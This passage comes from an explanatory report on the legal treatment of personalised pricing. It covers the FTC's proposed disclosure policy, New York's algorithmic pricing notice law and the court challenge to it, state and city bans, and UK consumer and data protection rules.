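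For support, the FTC points to industries where individual prices are normal and the law already requires an explanation. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that charges somebody more because of a credit report must notify that person, who can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Many states have similar rules for insurance premiums. Section 5 allows the FTC to use established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as its main basis. The comparison shows that companies can explain individual prices to customers. It is weaker evidence that retailers already have a duty to do so, because legislatures created the credit and insurance duties through specific laws.

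In a footnote, the FTC declines to take a position on whether a personalised price can be unfair even when the company fully discloses it. InfoLawGroup warns that, because of this footnote, companies can't treat disclosure as a safe harbour. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and other consumer groups have urged the agency to treat surveillance pricing as an unfair practice.

The unfairness test isn't limited to secret practices. A customer who knows about a higher price but has no realistic alternative still can't avoid it. If the company had been open about the price, the FTC couldn't rely on secrecy and would have to weigh personalised pricing itself against a common price. That would take evidence about who gains and who loses, which economists have gathered for only a few companies. The FTC would be most likely to succeed where customers are captive and the benefit to anyone else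 is small.

### The FTC's examples

All seven examples describe a company that uses personal data to charge more without adequate disclosure. InfoLawGroup finds three themes in them: the customer is vulnerable, in a hurry or unable to shop around. Each of these lowers the customer's price sensitivity, e in the pricing formula, without raising the cost of supplying the product. The FTC offers the examples for discussion, not as rulings on what is legal.

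In one FTC example, a hotel charges more because its data suggests that the guest is travelling to a funeral. Hotels are a less obvious choice than groceries, since travellers know that room rates change from day to day, but the FTC's point must be that travellers expect rates to change for everyone. A hotel that raises all its prices because a large funeral has filled a small town is using dynamic pricing. If it raises the price only for one mourner, while the guest in the next room who booked at the same moment pays the usual rate, it is treating grief as a sign that the mourner won't cancel. The mourner would probably want to know that the price was personalised, and could then try another hotel.

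A ride-hailing company that charges a passenger more because the passenger's phone has no rival apps is responding to a lack of competition. Disclosure would work unusually well here, because the passenger could install another app and compare prices within a few minutes. Disclosure would do very little in the FTC's other ride-hailing example, where a company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because data suggests that the passenger has a life-threatening condition. Few people in an emergency will stop to compare fares. If the FTC ever decides that some disclosed prices are unfair, it could well start with cases like this.

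A food delivery company that charges more to people who seem less able to leave home presents a similar problem. Some of those customers could order from a competitor, but they cannot walk to a shop instead, an option that normally limits the price of delivery.

In another example, a retailer learns from court filings that a customer was recently the victim of a crime, and raises the price of a home-security camera. Court filings are often public, so the example suggests that the FTC is concerned about any data about a person that a company uses to raise the price, not only private information.

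In the last example, a retailer raises a price on its website when the shopper is inside one of its stores or car parks. Somebody who has already made the trip is less likely to go elsewhere. The retailer needs only the phone's location at that moment, not a profile of the customer, and every shopper in the car park might see the same price. The FTC still treats the price as personalised, presumably because two people looking at the same page at the same time would pay different amounts for a reason neither could guess.

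### Prices that customers expect to vary

Besides surge fares, the FTC accepts fares that reflect features of the trip, and prices that differ between regions because of taxes, regulation or market conditions. In all these cases, anyone who made the same purchase in the same place would pay the same price.

Pricing by location can fall on either side of this line. A chain might charge more in a state with higher taxes to pass on a cost, or charge more in its own car park to exploit the fact that the customer has already arrived. A retailer that sets online prices by neighbourhood and charges more where it has few competitors is harder to classify. It could describe this as a regional difference in market conditions, but it could also be using each customer's address to estimate how likely they are to shop around. The smaller the areas, the more this resembles personalised pricing. The FTC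 does not explain how small an area can be before its price counts as personalised.

The FTC sets insurance and credit apart for a different reason. Their prices have to reflect the risk of insuring or lending to each person. This reasoning covers the part of a premium that pays for expected claims, but it doesn't obviously cover the margin. British insurers have set the margin by estimating how likely each customer is to leave, and an American insurer could do the same. Customers who expect worse drivers to pay more may not know that loyal customers might too. But the FTC is unlikely to test the point, because insurance is mainly a matter for the states.

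Advertising trade groups object that the proposal "will create confusion and uncertainty" (MediaPost, *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says*, 2026). They have some grounds for this, because a company has to decide what its customers expect before it knows whether it must disclose. The FTC gives clear answers only for shops at one end and for insurance, credit and surge fares at the other. However, a company that is unsure can choose to disclose, which is a fairly small burden.

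### Consent to the use of data

Section 5 may also apply to how a company obtains and uses the data behind a price. The FTC warns that collecting, using or disclosing personal data for personalised pricing may be unlawful without adequate disclosure or without consent. A company may also break the law if it uses personal data to set prices without sufficiently checking that people agreed to the data being collected for that purpose.

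Those last words matter most to companies that buy data. Suppose a parent enters three children's ages into a vaccination-tracking app. The app's owner sells the ages to a data broker, and a grocery chain buys them to set the parent's price for milk. The parent agreed to let the app store the ages, but not to pay more for milk because of them. Even if the chain displayed a perfect notice beside the price, it would still have to show that it had checked what the parent consented to. The same would be true if the chain used the ages to offer a discount, because this part of the proposal applies whether or not the price goes up.

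The FTC's precedents are earlier privacy cases, none of which was about prices. It accused the television maker Vizio of collecting viewing data without consent, and the rental company Aaron's of letting its franchisees install software on rented computers that secretly gathered private information. In a 2024 case against the location-data companies Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, Ferguson agreed that a company could be liable for using precise location data without sufficiently verifying consent, and the proposal uses almost the same wording. The FTC cites its own complaints and Ferguson's opinion, not court judgments, so these precedents are better evidence of what the agency believes than of what a judge would accept.

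The proposal does not explain how much checking is enough. A buyer might have to read the broker's contracts, inspect the consent screens people saw, or trace individual records back to their source, and the costs of these checks would differ enormously. BCLP complains that the FTC has raised more questions about privacy than it has answered. InfoLawGroup advises companies to trace every input to a consent and to examine purchased and licensed data most closely.

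### What the FTC must prove

The policy statement is not a law, and by its own terms it gives nobody any rights and binds neither the FTC nor the public. *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me*, from another law firm, Steptoe, stresses that the FTC would still have to prove a violation of an existing statute or rule. It could not win simply by showing that a company had ignored the statement.

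The statement would guide the FTC's investigations and enforcement priorities, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing seeks public comment* (2026). Wiley's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (2026) reports that Ferguson said in an interview that the FTC had active enforcement investigations into personalised pricing. These investigations are separate from the 6(b) study of nine companies.

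To win a deception case over the milk, the FTC would first have to prove that the chain's software used the number of children to set the price, which would require the chain's own records. The agency would then have to persuade the court that reasonable shoppers thought the displayed price was the same for everyone, and that knowing otherwise was likely to affect their decisions. An unfairness case would require evidence of shoppers' losses instead of their beliefs. None of the decisions cited in the proposal concerned a price set from personal data, so the first company to fight a case would test the legal theory as well as the facts.

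### What money the FTC can recover

If the FTC wins its first case against a company under Section 5 alone, it can usually stop the practice but can't easily get customers their money back. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction. For decades the agency also used Section 13(b) to obtain refunds, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the section does not permit this.

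Ferguson has asked Congress to restore the power. *FTC oversight hearing* (2026), an account of his testimony, quotes him as calling this "one of the highest returns on investment Congress could make". He described a case about intimate images distributed without consent. The FTC obtained an injunction but could not get compensation for the victims, which he thought would have run to millions of dollars.

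The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the Act, but the process is slower. It must first win a case before its own administrative judge and commissioners and obtain a final order telling the company to stop. It can then go to federal court to recover customers' losses, but only if it proves that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In the milk example, the chain could keep the $6.24 million for years while the FTC completed both stages, and keep it permanently if the judge considered the practice merely unclear. A final policy statement might help the FTC meet the reasonable-person test. Ferguson said in August that the draft would put businesses "on notice", according to the FTC, and a company that hid its personalised prices after such a warning would find it harder to claim ignorance.

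The FTC normally cannot impose a fine for a first breach of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if a company breaks an order that already applies to it, knowingly breaks a formal FTC rule, or does something it knew the FTC had condemned in an earlier contested case against someone else. A policy statement is neither a rule nor an order, so breaching one does not by itself trigger these penalties. To make penalties available for hidden personalised prices in general, the FTC would have to win a final order in a contested case about them and then send the decision to other companies.

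Companies that sell online subscriptions, event tickets or short-term lodging face a greater financial risk because other laws also apply to them. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires anyone selling a subscription online to disclose all material terms before taking payment details, and the FTC can seek refunds and penalties for a first violation. Steptoe infers from the proposal that the FTC may regard the use of personal data to set a subscription price as a material term. If so, a grocery app that personalised its annual membership fee without disclosing it could owe refunds on the fee, even though the FTC would struggle to recover anything for personalised milk prices. A separate FTC rule on misleading fees, with similar remedies, covers event tickets and short-term lodging. It could apply to the hotel in the funeral example only if the FTC showed that the hotel had misled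 the guest about a fee, and a higher room rate may not count as a fee.

Companies often pay to settle cases. In December 2025, Instacart agreed to refund customers $60 million to settle an FTC lawsuit over alleged deceptive tactics unrelated to its price tests. The amount a company will offer depends partly on what it could lose at trial, so weak remedies under Section 5 also weaken the FTC's position in negotiations.

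Customers may have better prospects under state law. The law firm Skadden (2026) notes that many state consumer protection statutes use Section 5 as a guide to what is unfair or deceptive, and that consumers can generally sue under them. A state court could adopt the FTC's reasoning about hidden prices and award damages to a shopper whom the FTC could not compensate.

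## US price notices, and the states that go further

To follow the FTC's proposal, a company has to tell customers more than that a price is personalised. New York already requires a notice with wording set by its legislature, while Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have banned some personalised prices. A national retailer may therefore have to explain a price in one state and withdraw it in another.

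### What the FTC wants a notice to contain

The FTC asks companies to disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it, and the types of data used, such as past purchases. The basis is what the company was trying to work out, such as the customer's willingness to pay. The notice also has to be clear and conspicuous, which probably rules out a line in the privacy policy.

The FTC thinks it would probably be misleading to tell a shopper only that a price was "specially selected" for them, because the phrase leaves out important information. In 1937 the Supreme Court ruled against a publisher that had used the same phrase, falsely telling customers that they had been "specially selected" to receive free books and were paying a reduced price for an updating service. The phrase may be literally true of a personalised price, since software selected it, but most shoppers would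 think it meant a good deal and would not suspect that the software might have raised the price.

The FTC also describes a notice that would probably be adequate, provided it is accurate and complete. It explains that the price depends on the customer's estimated willingness to pay, and that the estimate comes from their earlier purchases from the same retailer through the same account. In plain language, it might read:

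> We set this price for you personally, based on our estimate of how much you are willing to pay. We made that estimate from your past purchases through this account.

A shopper who reads this notice can check whether someone else has been using the account, look at the price while logged out, or try another shop. The FTC wants a notice both to make these steps possible and to alert people that they might want to take them.

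The grocery chain that charges large families more for milk would need a different notice. If it bought the children's ages from a data broker, it could write:

> This price is personalised. We use the number and ages of the children we believe live with you to estimate how much your household will pay for milk. We bought this information from a data broker.

The FTC's own example includes the source of the data, although the source is not one of its three items, so a cautious company would include it too. A notice saying "We use your data to bring you personalised prices and great value" would leave out both the basis and the type of data. It could also be deceptive in its own right if the price had gone up.

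The three items do not include the price other people pay. A parent who reads the milk notice might guess that $4.40 is more than the neighbours are paying, but could not tell how much more. The proposal also doesn't explain how detailed the list of data types must be. A pricing model may use hundreds of inputs. Few shoppers would read a full list, but a heading such as "shopping data" could hide the one input that matters. Whatever level of detail a company chooses, it has to update the notice if its retrained model relies on different data.

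### The older model: credit notices

The FTC's model is the adverse-action notice. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company must send one if a credit report played any part in its decision to charge somebody more or turn them down.

Suppose a lender quotes a borrower 9 per cent instead of 7 per cent on a $10,000 loan because the borrower's credit report lists a missed payment by somebody with a similar name. The mistake would cost the borrower about $200 in the first year. Without a notice, the borrower would probably assume that 9 per cent was the going rate. The notice leads them to the report, where they can find and dispute the missed payment.

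The notice works well because it arrives just when an error is about to cost the borrower money and directs them to a particular file whose facts they can check. The FTC argues that these notices, and similar ones for insurance in states such as California, Virginia and Washington, help people avoid higher prices based on incorrect data or on behaviour they could change.

A retail notice would be less useful for correcting errors, because the FTC's proposal gives shoppers no right to see the underlying data. Parents whose children have left home would learn from the milk notice that the chain uses the number of children, but not that its records still list three. If they complained, the proposal would not require the chain to correct the record. An estimate of willingness to pay is even harder to dispute, because a shopper who says they would never pay $4.40 for milk is challenging a forecast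 rather than a verifiable fact such as a missed payment.

### New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act

New York enacted its law in May 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025) requires companies to display this sentence with any price that an algorithm sets using the customer's personal data: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The notice must appear at or near the price, at the same time and in the same medium, in lettering an average consumer can easily see and understand. According to the law firm Proskauer, the notice has begun to appear in food delivery apps.

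The Act covers anyone doing business in New York who sells to consumers there, and its definitions are broad. An algorithm is any automated process that follows a set of rules, so even a single instruction to take 10 per cent off for anyone who hasn't ordered in 60 days would count, without any machine learning. Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. The Act classes personalised algorithmic pricing as a kind of "dynamic pricing", which it defines as pricing that fluctuates with conditions, but a price needs a notice only if the algorithm also uses personal data.

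Unlike the FTC's proposal, the Act does not depend on what customers expect, so it is easier to apply but also covers many harmless prices. It has no general exemption for discounts, so a coffee shop's app would have to show the notice to a regular customer who got a dollar off because of their loyalty record. Prices based on location can also require the notice. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes how a San Francisco news outlet's reporter changed a web browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest paid less than San Franciscans for the same hotel rooms. A booking site that priced rooms for New Yorkers by the location of their devices would probably have to display the notice.

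The Act is harder to apply to random price tests. A test that picks a price at random for each visit uses no personal data. But companies usually want returning customers to see the same price, and may use account numbers to assign them to test groups. An account number identifies a consumer, so the Act arguably applies even though the company knows nothing about how much that person would pay.

The main exemptions are for insurers and for financial institutions covered by certain federal and state laws. The Act also exempts a price offered to an existing subscriber if it is lower than the price in their subscription agreement. Ride-hailing companies do not have to show the notice if they use a passenger's location only to calculate a fare from mileage and trip duration. That exemption probably does not cover personal promotions like those Uber and Lyft say they offer to win back lapsed riders.

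The sentence New York requires would probably not satisfy the FTC. It discloses that the price is personalised, but not the basis or the type of data used. A shopper can't tell whether the company has used a loyalty card or a record of their children's ages. However, the Act doesn't stop a retailer from following the required sentence with the two or three sentences of explanation the FTC wants.

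### Enforcing the Act

Only the state can enforce the Act, which gives consumers no right to sue, according to the law firm BCLP. If the attorney general has reason to believe a company is breaking the law, she must first send a letter listing the violations and setting a deadline to fix them. She can go to court only if the company is still breaking the law after the deadline. She does not have to prove that anyone was harmed, and the court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation.

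The maximum penalty depends on what counts as a violation, which the Act doesn't define. If every display of a price without a notice were a separate violation, 5,000 page views could cost a company up to $5 million. If the company's failure to adapt its website were a single violation, the maximum could be $1,000. Either way, a company that corrects the problem after receiving the letter should pay nothing under the Act, so it has little financial reason to comply before then.

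New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has asked shoppers to report missing notices. ConsumerAffairs' *Algorithmic pricing law takes effect in New York* suggests they look up the same item on another browser, device or account, or ask a friend to check. This can show that prices differ, but not why. To find out why, James's office can demand company records, as it has done with Instacart.

### The retailers' First Amendment challenge

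The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued on 2 July 2025, six days before the Act was due to take effect. It argued that the required sentence violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The state put the law on hold during the case, and James agreed not to apply it to that period, according to Retail Insight Network. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the lawsuit on 8 October, and the Act took effect on 10 November, as Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) reports.

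The outcome depended largely on which constitutional test applied. When a law restricts advertising or other commercial speech, courts use "intermediate scrutiny". The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't overly restrictive. Courts apply an easier test, named after the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, to a law that only makes a company disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products. The disclosure must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

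The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) argues that the notice is misleading even when it is literally true. It says "personal data" suggests income or health records, when a shop may know only that the customer has left a pair of shoes in an online basket. It also argues that shoppers will assume the algorithm raised the price, though the algorithm may have cut it to clear stock.

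Rakoff rejected this argument. He reasoned that the sentence is necessarily accurate, because a company has to display it only if an algorithm did use personal data to set the price. *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, includes extracts from his opinion. The retailers had relied on a case in which another court objected to a warning that a chemical was "known" to cause cancer, because ordinary consumers would misunderstand the word's technical legal meaning. Rakoff found no such difference between the legal and everyday meanings of "algorithm" or "personal data", and called the retailers' predictions about shoppers' reactions speculative.

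Rakoff also held that the sentence is uncontroversial. Retailers may dislike it, but restaurants disliked having to print calorie counts on their menus, and an appeals court had upheld that requirement. The sentence is neutral on whether algorithmic pricing is good or bad, and retailers remain free to argue that the practice benefits society. The retailers also objected to the burden of repeating the sentence on search results, product pages, shopping baskets and advertisements. Rakoff replied that a web page has more room than a printed advertisement, and that the notice would not prevent retailers from communicating their own message.

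The retailers' best argument on appeal is that Rakoff decided too early. He dismissed the case before either side had gathered evidence, at a stage when a court is supposed to accept a plaintiff's plausible factual claims. Whether New Yorkers read the sentence as a sign of a price increase is a factual question, and a survey could answer it. Rakoff called the retailers' account speculative but did not let them amend their complaint to support it. The Second Circuit appeals court could send the case back for evidence without ruling the law unconstitutional.

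James defended the ruling in the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026), filed in February. MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law* quotes her argument that accurate information about how their data is used lets people "make more informed purchasing decisions". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, supported her the same month in its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, has urged the court to find the law unconstitutional. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

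A decision against New York would not necessarily undermine the FTC's proposal. The retailers argue that the Act applies even when nobody has been deceived, whereas the FTC asks for a notice only where customers would otherwise assume that everyone pays the same. The FTC also lets companies choose their own wording, so the shoe shop could explain that the price is lower because of what is in the customer's basket. This explanation would remove most of the false impression the retailers complain about, but it would take up more of the screen.

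### States and cities with bans

Maryland was the first state to ban some personalised prices, and Connecticut followed in June 2026. Silverstein (2026) reports that both states bar retailers from using personally identifiable data to customise prices. Such a rule targets personalised pricing rather than dynamic pricing, although the article is titled *Connecticut becomes second state to regulate dynamic pricing*.

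Smalley reports that New Jersey also has a ban and that Seattle's was signed into law in October. California is not on her list of states with bans, but it has other ways to challenge individual prices. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by several California district attorneys, who had accused it of showing customers lower prices in the car park than inside the store. The district attorneys must have relied on more general laws, because the settlement came three years before New York passed its notice law, which Retail Insight Network calls the first of its kind in the country.

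New York State's legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing in June 2026, but it was not yet law in late November. Campbell (2026), in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, reports that lawmakers sent the bill to the governor, Kathy Hochul, without also banning electronic shelf labels. These labels let shops change prices quickly, but they normally show everyone the same price. On 19 November, Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the bill, according to Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*. Supporters worry that she may sign only a weaker version.

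New York City's council passed its own ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, welcomed the vote, but the bill was not yet law. EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* urges him to sign it. The bill covers retailers and other businesses, and would let the city's consumer protection department fine them up to $1,000 for each violation. The state's notice law has the same maximum fine, but under the city's bill a company could not avoid liability by displaying a notice.

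The city's bill exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent". The council's examples include loyalty programmes, buy-one-get-one-free deals, and discounts for veterans and students. Most of these have published terms, so a customer can find out how to qualify. A pharmacy that secretly sends a discount code to occasional buyers but not regular ones would find it harder to call the offer transparent. Without a transparency condition, a company could disguise a personal surcharge by setting a high list price and offering personal discounts.

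Bans may also be harder to defend under the First Amendment than notices. In September 2026 another federal judge in New York, Valerie Caproni, temporarily blocked part of a state law that barred landlords from setting rents on the recommendations of certain software. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, the stricter test that Rakoff had declined to use for the notice. Caproni thought the law would probably fail that test, but called the decision close.

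Devlin expects the reasoning to threaten laws that restrict pricing recommendations, whether they regulate the software companies or the businesses that follow the advice. Bans that apply to software vendors are probably most at risk. A state could argue that a shop charging one customer $4.40 and another $4.00 is engaging in conduct rather than speech, and that governments have long regulated what businesses may charge. If a court agreed, a ban on charging such prices could survive even if a ban on recommending them did not.

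### Is notice enough?

The FTC focuses on disclosure partly because it lacks the power to ban personalised pricing outright. State legislatures have that power, so they have to decide whether customers who know about the practice still need protection from it.

Supporters of bans may also support notices. EPIC defended New York's notice law in court in February and testified for the city's ban in June. One reason to want both is that a customer who gets a notice still has to read it, work out whether the price is a bad one and find another seller. Smalley reports a broader objection from George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Shoppers used to be more or less anonymous when a shop set its prices, and this protected them because the shop could not tell who would pay more. Disclosure does not restore that protection, since the shop still knows as much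 about the customer.

Businesses reply that a ban would also take away discounts. The Business Council of New York State, which began a six-figure campaign against the state and city bills in November, argues that the state bill's wording would stop companies from giving certain discounts based on personal data. James's office, which helped write the bill, disputes this reading. A clearer exemption could settle the disagreement over coupons and loyalty schemes, but some people would still pay more if companies had to charge everyone the same price.

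In the milk example, a ban that led the chain to charge everyone $4.10 would save each large family 30 cents a carton and cost every other household 10 cents. If everyone kept buying the same amount, customers would save money overall only if there were fewer than three other households for every large family. Even if customers did not save overall, a legislature might still prefer the single price because it thinks it unfair for families to pay more for having children.

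The National Retail Federation cites economic research to show that algorithmic pricing benefits consumers, but the studies it cites on airline fares and restaurant deliveries are about dynamic pricing. They may show that software can set prices efficiently, but not that customers gain when it uses their personal data. The retailers also cite a more relevant background note for the OECD, which concludes that personalised pricing typically promotes competition and often makes consumers better off. The ZipRecruiter study also gives some support to the retailers' fear about discounts, since most customers in it stood to gain from personalised prices, though customers as a group did not.

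The retailers oppose compulsory notices as well as bans. They expect some shoppers who see New York's sentence beside a discount to assume the shop has exploited them and abandon the purchase. If enough shoppers did this, a company might stop offering personal discounts, and the notice would have much the same effect as a ban. The risk is greater with New York's sentence than with the FTC's fuller notice, because the same eleven words appear beside both a loyalty reward and a surcharge based on someone's children.

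Notices are least useful to customers who have no time to look elsewhere. To support its ban, New York City's council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company, who alleged that its app charged people more for the same ride if their phone batteries were low. A passenger who saw a notice about this might have time to open a rival app, but searching would drain the battery further. A ban would protect that passenger without requiring them to do anything, if investigators could get the company's records and prove that the battery level had affected the fare.

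## What UK companies must tell customers, and whether notices work

No UK rule expressly requires a seller to tell customers that it has personalised a price. Since May 2022, EU Directive 2019/2161 has required a trader selling online, by phone or on the doorstep to tell consumers before they buy if it used automated decision-making to personalise the price. The UK had left the EU before member states had to adopt the directive. A retailer that personalises prices on both its French and British websites must therefore tell its French customers, but whether it must tell its British customers depends on more general laws.

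The EU duty is fairly light. A trader can meet it with one sentence, and need not explain the basis for the price, name the data used or say whether personalisation raised the price. The required notice is closer to New York's than to the one the FTC wants. The duty does not apply to prices that change only with demand, or to purchases made in a shop. Passenger transport is also exempt, including air fares and probably ride-hailing. The directive left out financial services too, although the EU has since passed a similar rule for many financial services sold at a distance.

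### When silence is a misleading omission

The main UK law is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which bans misleading omissions. A seller breaks the law by leaving out information the average consumer needs if having it would probably have changed that consumer's decision. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *Guidance for Traders on Pricing Practices* (2026), from the professional body for local consumer protection officers, lists entering a shop and clicking on a link among these decisions. So if a British grocer copied the American chain in the FTC's example and charged large families £4.40 for milk instead of £4.00, the CMA might not have to show that parents would have refused to buy if they had known. It could argue that they would have opened a rival's app.

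The test resembles the American one for deception, but it suits hidden personalised prices better in two ways. First, the CMA can treat the seller's silence itself as the offence, provided customers needed the information, whereas the FTC has to argue that a displayed price makes that silence misleading. Second, the Act deals with the problem that customers' expectations may fade as they hear more about personalised pricing. If a trader has concealed something, the law treats the average consumer as not knowing it, even if they could have learned it elsewhere. A British grocer could not easily defend a concealed surcharge by citing newspaper articles about the practice, though it might dispute that saying nothing amounts to concealment.

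It is harder to show that customers need to know that a price is personalised. A grocer could reply that a customer who sees milk at £4.40 on the screen has enough information to decide whether it is worth buying. The CMA has not settled this question, and its closest guidance concerns dynamic pricing. In its 2025 policy paper, the CMA suggested that customers may need to know that prices can change, what makes them change, and the range they may fall within. Most of the businesses it consulted did not expressly tell customers that they used dynamic pricing. The CMA's *Tips for businesses using dynamic pricing* (2025) warns businesses not to assume that customers know how they set prices.

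Under the same approach, a seller using personalised pricing would disclose that the price is personal, which facts about the customer affect it, and the lowest and highest prices other people pay. Neither New York nor the FTC asks sellers to disclose the price range. The range may be the most useful of the three, because a parent who sees £4.40 beside a range of £4.00 to £4.40 knows they are paying the top price.

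The Act also contains a catch-all duty of professional diligence, which the Chartered Trading Standards Institute explains as the skill and care that honest market practice or good faith requires. This duty could apply to a personalised price that no specific rule covers, such as a higher hotel rate for a bereaved guest who has to attend a funeral. But the CMA would again have to show that the practice was likely to change the average consumer's decision, and that guest may book the room regardless.

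### The CMA's guidance on displaying prices

The CMA's price transparency guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), is mainly about fees. A seller that describes a product and gives its price must normally include every charge the customer cannot avoid. A hotel breaks this rule if it advertises two nights for £200 and adds a £25 weekend surcharge per night at the end of the booking, because the customer cannot book those nights for less than £250.

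A personalised price can easily pass this test, because an app that shows a parent £4.40 and charges £4.40 has given the total price. The guidance also requires an advertised price to be "realistic, meaningful and attainable", meaning that most consumers could buy at that price. A grocer whose posters advertised milk at £4.00 would breach this requirement if its app charged most customers more, but the requirement would do little to restrict a price shown only on one customer's phone.

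The rule for personal discounts is clearer. If a seller advertises a reduction that only some people can have, such as new customers or NHS workers, the CMA expects it to say explicitly who qualifies. If the grocer lists milk at £4.40 and advertises a £4.00 offer for small households, it must explain who can get the offer. If it instead shows each customer only their own price, this rule doesn't apply, even though the families pay the same as they would under the offer. A grocer that wanted to avoid explaining its prices would therefore have a reason not to advertise discounts, and the CMA would have to rely on the law of omissions.

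In April 2026, the Chartered Trading Standards Institute added a rule to its guidance for traders who promote a product with more than one selling price, such as a lower price for loyalty card holders. They must show each price close to the product, along with any conditions, without customers having to ask. The rule was probably not meant for apps that compute thousands of personal prices, which could hardly list them all. The guidance also has no statutory force, so a court is free to disregard it.

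### What the CMA has enforced

The CMA can fine companies that break consumer law and order them to compensate customers. It has used these powers often, but none of its cases appears to have been about personalised prices.

The CMA's investigations began with a review of more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors, according to SCL's *CMA issues final price transparency guidance and launches first investigations* (2025). The review found possible problems such as late fees and misleading countdown timers, and led to investigations of eight businesses in November 2025. By October 2026, the total had reached 20. In the progress report *Direct consumer enforcement*, Emma Cochrane (2026), the CMA's head of consumer protection, counts seven settled cases, and more than £11.8 million in fines and £2.3 million in redress since April. The subjects investigated include hidden charges, fake reviews and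 the way Microsoft told subscribers about new AI features.

The newest cases follow the same pattern. On 19 November the CMA (2026) provisionally found that the ticket site viagogo had failed to show buyers the total price upfront. EconoTimes' *UK Watchdog Opens Pricing Investigations Into Gym and Travel Firms* (2026) reports three more investigations into whether customers see compulsory charges early enough. A hidden fee is much easier to prove than a hidden personal price, because an investigator can take screenshots of the booking process. To prove personalisation, the CMA would need the company's data and software.

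The CMA could gain the power to demand demonstrations of algorithms, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026). The CMA's current work on pricing software, however, mostly concerns collusion. In March 2026 it began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a data service. Rivals that use the same tool to keep prices high may harm customers even if they don't personalise them.

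Even with better evidence, the CMA could challenge only some personalised prices. Members of a House of Commons committee asked Hayley Fletcher, a CMA official, whether the law lets companies such as Tesco charge poor people 10 per cent more for their shopping than people in a middle-class area down the road. She said it does, as long as the companies do not mislead their customers. The chair replied that the committee might conclude there was a gap in the law. The example concerned prices for whole neighbourhoods, but the same reasoning applies to prices set for individuals. The CMA can use consumer law against companies that conceal personalised pricing, but it cannot challenge the price itself except in unusual cases.

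### Automated prices under data protection law

UK data protection law applies whenever a company uses personal data to set a price, even if the customer has not been misled. The law firm Browne Jacobson says the practice is not unlawful in itself, but the company needs a lawful basis for using the data, such as the customer's consent or a legitimate business interest. The company must also tell people what it uses their data for. Most companies do this in a privacy notice, which few shoppers read.

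Stricter duties apply when software makes a significant decision about a customer without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the customer or a similarly serious one. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company could make such decisions only if the customer explicitly consented, the decision was necessary for a contract, or another law allowed it. The Act lets companies rely on most other lawful bases, including their own legitimate interests, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data such as health records. The company must still tell the customer about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

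These safeguards come closer than any other UK rule to requiring a notice of a personalised price, but they probably cover few prices. In 2018 guidance that the UK regulator helped to draw up, European data protection regulators gave the example of a price so high that it effectively bars somebody from a product. An extra 40p for milk falls far short of that, but a £3,000 motor premium that keeps a young driver off the road might qualify. If it did, a manager's approval of the pricing model as a whole would not exempt the insurer, because nobody would have considered that driver's premium.

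The parent buying milk may get more use from the more ordinary rights to see the personal data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. A parent whose children have left home could find that the grocer's records still list three children at home, and make it update them. An estimate of how much the parent is willing to pay is also personal data, so the parent could ask to see it.

The FTC wants to alert shoppers at the moment of purchase but gives them no access to the data a company holds about them. UK law gives them that access on request, but only shoppers who already suspect personalised pricing are likely to ask. The Information Commissioner can fine a company that ignores these rights up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

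### What financial firms must explain

The FCA's Consumer Duty goes further than general consumer law, which mainly forbids misleading people. Under its "consumer understanding" outcome, a financial firm must give retail customers the information they need to make timely and properly informed decisions, in a form they are likely to understand. Where appropriate, the firm must also test its communications on customers and monitor whether they work. If an insurer finds that most customers misread its renewal letter, it can't defend the letter solely on the ground that it is accurate.

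But the Duty does not expressly require insurers to reveal how they personalise a premium. In the earlier example, two drivers both pay £90, one because of a higher expected claims cost and the other because the insurer thinks they are unlikely to shop around. The insurer could explain the cover and the price clearly to both without telling the second driver that a larger share of their premium is profit. The FCA could argue that the second driver needs this information to make an informed decision, but it has relied mainly on more specific rules.

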